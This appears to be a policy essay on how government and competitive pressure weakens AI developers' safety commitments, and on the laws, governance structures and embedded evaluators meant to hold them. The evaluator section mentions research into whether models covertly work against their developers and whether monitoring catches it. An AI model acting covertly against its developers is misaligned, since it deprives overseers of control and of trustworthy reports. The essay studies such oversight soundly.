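The Pentagon had alternatives before the dispute began. In July 2025 it signed up Google, OpenAI and xAI alongside Anthropic, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Officials quoted by The Next Web later sought to avoid depending on any one company "or set of limitations".

A buyer with several suppliers needs only one to agree. Suppose four developers each have an 80% chance of refusing a demand and decide independently. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the buyer will probably get what it wants even though each developer is likely to refuse. With eight developers, the chance that all refuse falls to 17%. Real companies watch each other, so a refusal might encourage others to hold out, but it also leaves more business for any company that gives in.

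Replacing a supplier still takes time, particularly if its product is better. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform only on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Six months after the break, The Next Web's prediction that any company setting limits "will be replaced" was coming true on that platform, although parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model.

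Anthropic's refusal may nevertheless have helped its rivals negotiate. Officials who had just lost one major supplier had a reason to accept some limits from OpenAI, and public attention to Anthropic's two red lines made it harder for OpenAI to sign without addressing them.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It also let the contract lapse. On 4 February 2025, Google removed this pledge from its AI principles. In the new text, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any type of product.

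James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google's competitors had already opened their AI to more military use in 2024, when OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began supplying Claude to those agencies through Palantir.

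The announcement came 15 days after Trump's inauguration, so Google may also have been anticipating the new administration's wishes. But there is no known demand from the administration, and the military had been a valuable customer under Biden too. Hassabis may have sincerely changed his mind. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he reportedly insisted that the military should not use its technology. His stated reason now was that the world had changed, and competition was a large part of that change.

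Dropping the pledge removed an obstacle, though it did not commit Google to any contract. By the time the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", Google's employees could no longer cite a published company ban on weapons work.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's promise to pause was the strictest clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to make it safe, Anthropic would stop training or delay release until its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026.

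Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement: the capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and the strictest safeguards were "very hard to meet unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

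The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the model is safe. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. The policy requires no delay in the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

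#### Was the Pentagon responsible?

The rewrite that led to version 3.0 started long before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, although the new version took effect the same day and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* put the two events together in its headline. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He is not a neutral witness, but the company's archive of safety goals supports his account. The archive, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), dates one of the goals that accompanied the new policy to 19 February, five days before the ultimatum.

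The change also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. He wanted fewer restrictions on how the military used Claude, and a promise to pause development of future models did not limit that use. Two days later, Anthropic publicly refused his demand. The ultimatum is therefore unlikely to have caused the change.

The government may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic blamed the political climate partly because no law obliged its competitors to stop when it did, and the administration had opposed strict AI regulation. Karnofsky gives this less weight, saying he had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely and that his main aim was to correct flaws in the policy's design.

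#### The case for dropping it

Karnofsky argues that the old policy required something Anthropic could not deliver in time. The next levels of safeguards would probably have required protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the thresholds for those safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection that quickly without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

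He also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to one of its models because it could no longer show that the model's biological risks were low. More than nine months later, despite a large trial, it still could not show that they were high. If Anthropic had halted development on such evidence, other companies and governments might have concluded that it was raising a false alarm.

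GovAI explains that the old rule also gave a company a strong reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would require it to pause. Removing that requirement could make the company's risk assessments more honest. GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more positively. They thought admitting the limits of a promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow.

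#### The case against

Critics reply that people had already relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic gained trust, staff and support by letting people believe the commitment was firm. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In an earlier exchange, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused a doubter of not having read the policy.

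Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The original version allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from 2024, also allowed them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, rather than only follow a reckless rival.

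The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought, but GovAI notes that breaking it would have attracted scrutiny, and that a pause would have shown how seriously Anthropic took the danger. A report that admits high risk while explaining why the company is going ahead is less likely to have the same effect. Other developers may also copy the new, weaker promise without copying the reports.

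Both sides can be right. The company was more honest to drop a promise it expected to break than to keep it on paper, but dropping it also gave outsiders good reason to doubt its next promise.

#### What happened afterwards

Anthropic released four more versions of the policy by July. Version 3.1 stated that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. By version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) said the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent that isn't tied to any specific event.

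Some changes affected who could check Anthropic's work. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose in general terms when it has removed material from a public risk report. But it must now show the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says the smaller group protects sensitive information as the company grows.

The company also rewrote the threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is for progress to reach twice its rate before AI contributed significantly. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling that rate would mean two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI tools made researchers much more productive but a chip shortage kept overall progress steady, this test would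 not be met. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it could postpone the duties that apply to highly capable models.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest AI model by at least six weeks, and might extend the delay if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describe a delay to training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a delay to release and limits on staff use. Amodei also said that Anthropic had recently held back other models while it improved its defences against misuse.

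Anthropic was thus still willing to pause after ending its pause commitment, but the delay was voluntary and the company set its length. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz had said in April that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is short, and Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors at least did not seem to expect much damage.

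### Why Anthropic kept one promise and dropped another

In February 2026 the same leaders dropped a safety commitment, though no official is known to have asked them to, and kept two use restrictions despite an explicit threat. The company's character can't explain why they treated these promises differently, but the promises differed in several ways.

Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers if it had kept the pause commitment. Keeping the restrictions put military contracts and some other business at risk, but the company could still train and sell new models. By May its valuation had risen from $380 billion to about $900 billion, according to The Next Web. Anthropic could not have known in February that this would happen. It might also have behaved differently if the government had threatened its chips or data centres.

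The restrictions were also easier to apply than the pause commitment. Whether a contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans is a yes-or-no question, whereas Anthropic's own scientists could not tell whether some models had crossed a danger threshold. Dropping the restrictions would have meant visibly surrendering to a named official in front of employees and customers who cared about them. Anthropic ended the pause commitment under pressure from competitors, not an official, and could present the change as an improvement to its policy.

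Timing probably mattered too. Amodei had to decide about the restrictions that week, while the pause commitment concerned models that did not yet exist. Mowshowitz sees more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. The comparison covers only one company, but it suggests that a government can weaken safety promises that would put a company at a disadvantage without threatening anyone, by letting a careful developer's competitors continue.

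## Which arrangements could make safety commitments harder to break

Several safeguards could make safety promises harder to break, though each does little against some kinds of pressure. Legislators have turned some promises into legal duties. Developers have given outsiders power over their boards and let evaluators into their offices, and some have made promises jointly.

### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

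California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the strictest duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of model weights. It must also comply with the framework, so it breaks the law if it ignores its own thresholds.

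A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

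New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a tougher version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and that the final text closely tracks California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. But New York also created a specialist regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

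The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties directly, whatever a company's framework promises. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
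|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and adhere to it | Test models and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
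| Who can seek or impose penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The American penalties are too small to outweigh serious pressure from a government. A $1 million fine is trivial beside the billions that Anthropic expected its dispute with the Pentagon to cost. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The American state laws probably help more by giving managers a reason to refuse than by threatening fines. An executive can more easily tell an official that skipping a test would be illegal than that the company disapproves.

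SB 53 also leaves companies room to change or conceal their commitments. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, but it must describe what it removed as far as those concerns allow and keep the original for five years. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. A government that wanted a developer to drop a safeguard might therefore be able to put that demand in a contract.

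### When officials do not enforce the law

A statute constrains a company only if officials enforce it, and the US Justice Department chose not to enforce the TikTok law. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, so competitors and members of the public cannot bring a case if the attorney general does not.

California's attorney general, however, answers to the state's voters, not to the president. This makes state law more useful against pressure from Washington than a federal statute that the president's appointees would enforce. The European Commission is also independent of Washington, but it has to protect Europe's trade with the United States. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

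In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

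In April 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants a national standard, was preparing an AI bill that a Democratic colleague refused to co-sponsor, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Congress had not overridden the state laws by the end of November. A federal law could impose stricter duties than California does, but the government most able to press American developers would then enforce it.

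### Who can remove whom

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors who turn down a lucrative contract, because a shareholder would struggle to prove that they had to accept it, but it does not force them to turn it down. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the public purpose, and judges give directors wide discretion. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024 without announcing it.

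Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can change who runs the company. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors, and Anthropic said in 2023 that they would eventually choose a majority of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and a costly fight with a government might give shareholders a reason to do so.

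At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them at any time. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, secured these terms before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. However, when the new structure took effect, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were overseeing their own decisions.

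Both arrangements would make it hard for a government-friendly billionaire or a state fund to buy control of the company and drop its policies. They differ from Yandex's foundation, which the company negotiated with the Kremlin to give the state more influence. But neither arrangement protects a company from losing contracts or licences, and officials can threaten trustees and directors as easily as executives.

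The power to dismiss a chief executive may also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. If staff and investors side with a chief executive who has given in to a government, trustees may be unable to enforce the dismissal.

### Evaluators inside the company

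Boards and regulators mostly learn what managers choose to tell them, but an evaluator who works on site can check what managers say. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, six people from METR who now have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

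METR assessed Anthropic with extensive access to its private data, and the two sets of findings it published on 5 November show both the value and the limits of such access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could therefore publicly disagree with Anthropic about a central part of the company's framework.

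Readers could not fully check who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

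OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November. Their terms vary:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring systems again.
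- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

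Transluce's terms are tighter in one important way. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them, and will publicly report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

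These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than his pledge. Mowshowitz also criticises the gap, but credits OpenAI for choosing credible evaluators without being forced to.

Evaluators are well placed to detect compliance that exists only on paper, but have much less power to stop it. Gyges (2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. A bank examiner, by contrast, represents a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic counts against the claim that it is too friendly, but the criticism of its authority is hard to answer.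 Expelling METR would be embarrassing, but a company that feared its government more than bad publicity might do it.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support them. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers. But if the government funding them were also pressuring a developer, the evaluators would have a reason to overlook that pressure.

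### Employees who report a broken promise

Employees can also expose a broken promise. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

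If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief before trial.

SB 53 does not protect employees who report to journalists or foreign safety institutes. A state law also cannot protect someone from federal prosecution for revealing classified information, so employees are least safe when the federal government made the secret demand. Even so, employees in the United States have far more legal protection than the Chinese engineers who may need permission to travel.

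### Promises that rivals make together

A government can often replace a company that refuses its demands, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. That would be harder if developers committed to the same terms. In the earlier example, each of the four developers had an 80% chance of refusing a demand, and the chance that all four refused was 41%. If a shared promise raised each developer's chance of refusing to 95%, the chance that all four refused would rise to 81%. A shared promise also removes one of Anthropic's reasons for ending its pause commitment, the fear of falling behind.

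Antitrust law makes such promises risky in the United States. Companies generally may not agree with each other to refuse a customer or restrict what they sell, and good motives do not necessarily excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional body's rule barring engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their pay.

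Both cases were about money, so a court might treat an agreement to forbid mass surveillance more leniently. But the Justice Department would decide whether to investigate, and it belongs to the same executive branch as the Pentagon. Developers could lower the risk by adopting the same terms separately, working through an open standards body, or lobbying for a law together, since the courts generally protect joint lobbying. Congress could also exempt agreements on safety. An exemption that depended on an official's approval would be less useful, since the official could withdraw that approval from companies that refused a demand.

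The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, shows how little a joint promise may require. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An American official could therefore still turn to Google instead, and a signatory that skipped a test could claim that testing was not appropriate.

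American developers have also made promises to Washington. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge could help against competitive pressure, because a company that dropped its evaluators would have to answer to the government, but it would help much less if the government wanted the evaluators kept away.

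### Operating in several countries

A developer can also spread its work across countries with independent courts. Staff, testers and records in London or Paris would be harder for Washington to reach quickly, and a company that sells in Europe must satisfy the European Commission as well as its own government. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories report to the Commission's AI Office on each of their most capable models around the time of release, so the Commission can notice something that the company's own government wanted hidden.

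Operating in several countries helps a company spread information more than it helps the company escape state pressure. American courts can order a company based in the United States to act through its foreign offices, and having a Dutch parent company did little to protect Yandex's business in Russia. Keeping copies of model weights in more places also gives thieves more targets. Each new country gains some influence over the company too, which helps only if that country's government is unlikely to make similar demands.

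### A test that a government wants skipped

Suppose an American developer has promised in its framework to spend four weeks testing whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it. A federal agency urgently wants the latest model for cyber defence, and wants other customers to have it too. An official calls the chief executive and asks the company to release the model in two weeks, skip the test and keep the request secret. The official mentions that the company has an export licence pending.

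The chief executive would have to tell a few people, and the testing team would notice that its work was no longer on the schedule. The outcome would then depend on who else found out.

| Safeguard | Who else would know | Who could object | Possible cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Readers of the release report, if it is honest | State attorney general | $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation in New York |
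| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, if a director or employee tells them | Trustees, by replacing directors | New leadership, probably after the release |
| OpenAI's foundation | Safety committee, if managers, staff or evaluators tell it | Safety committee | A halted release |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators, if the test is within their remit | Evaluators, in public | Loss of trust |
| Whistleblower protection | Whoever an employee tells | Employees and the attorney general | An investigation |
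| Paris Call | Probably nobody | Other signatories | Embarrassment |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, if the company releases the model in Europe | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |

Under SB 53, the company would have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model. It could admit the gap, lie about it (a second violation), or redact the passage on national security grounds. It could also rewrite its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later, two weeks or more after customers had started using the model. If the agency put the two-week deadline into a contract, the company could argue that the state law no longer applied.

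OpenAI's safety committee could act fastest, because it can stop a release without replacing anyone. But somebody would have to alert it within two weeks. Embedded evaluators might do that if their work covered biological testing. OpenAI's first four agreements mostly cover alignment and monitoring, so its evaluators might never notice a missing biological test.

A small group can keep a secret more easily than a large one. If three people know about a secret state request and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 27%. If 200 people know and each has only a 1% chance, it rises to 87%. Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees must see its complete risk reports could therefore be a useful safeguard, provided the reports make a missing test obvious. But employees influence one another, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

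A company could make a missing safety test visible without needing anyone to risk speaking out. Before training ends, it could publish a list of required tests and the date by which it will report each result, even if it reports only that the test took place. Regulators, evaluators and competitors would then see at once if an entry was left blank. An official who wanted a test left out would have to ask the company to break a dated public promise, and the company could truthfully reply that outsiders would notice.

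### The danger of a company that no government can move

A company with all these protections has trustees who choose their own successors, evaluators it picks itself, rivals that have agreed to the same terms, and offices in several countries. If it also controls some of the most powerful technology in the world, voters may have more to fear from it than from an official who wants a test skipped. Governments also sometimes have good reasons to hurry. In the example, the agency might be trying to stop an attack on hospitals, and protecting patients might matter more than finishing the four-week test.

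This objection is not decisive, because most of the safeguards keep companies subject to the law. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act give public authorities more power over developers, and a trust or an evaluator cannot excuse a company from obeying a valid court order. The safeguards are meant to make governments use powers that are lawful, public and open to challenge. The joint promises and foreign offices deserve more suspicion, because companies could use them to resist legitimate laws as well as private threats.

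A legislature could allow for emergencies without allowing secret telephone calls by letting a named official waive a test through a written order that gives the reason and an end date. The company could ask a judge to suspend the order, a legislative committee would receive a copy immediately, and the public would see it after a fixed period. The agency could still have its model in two weeks if the danger was real. The same procedure could also let officials order a company to run a test it would rather skip.
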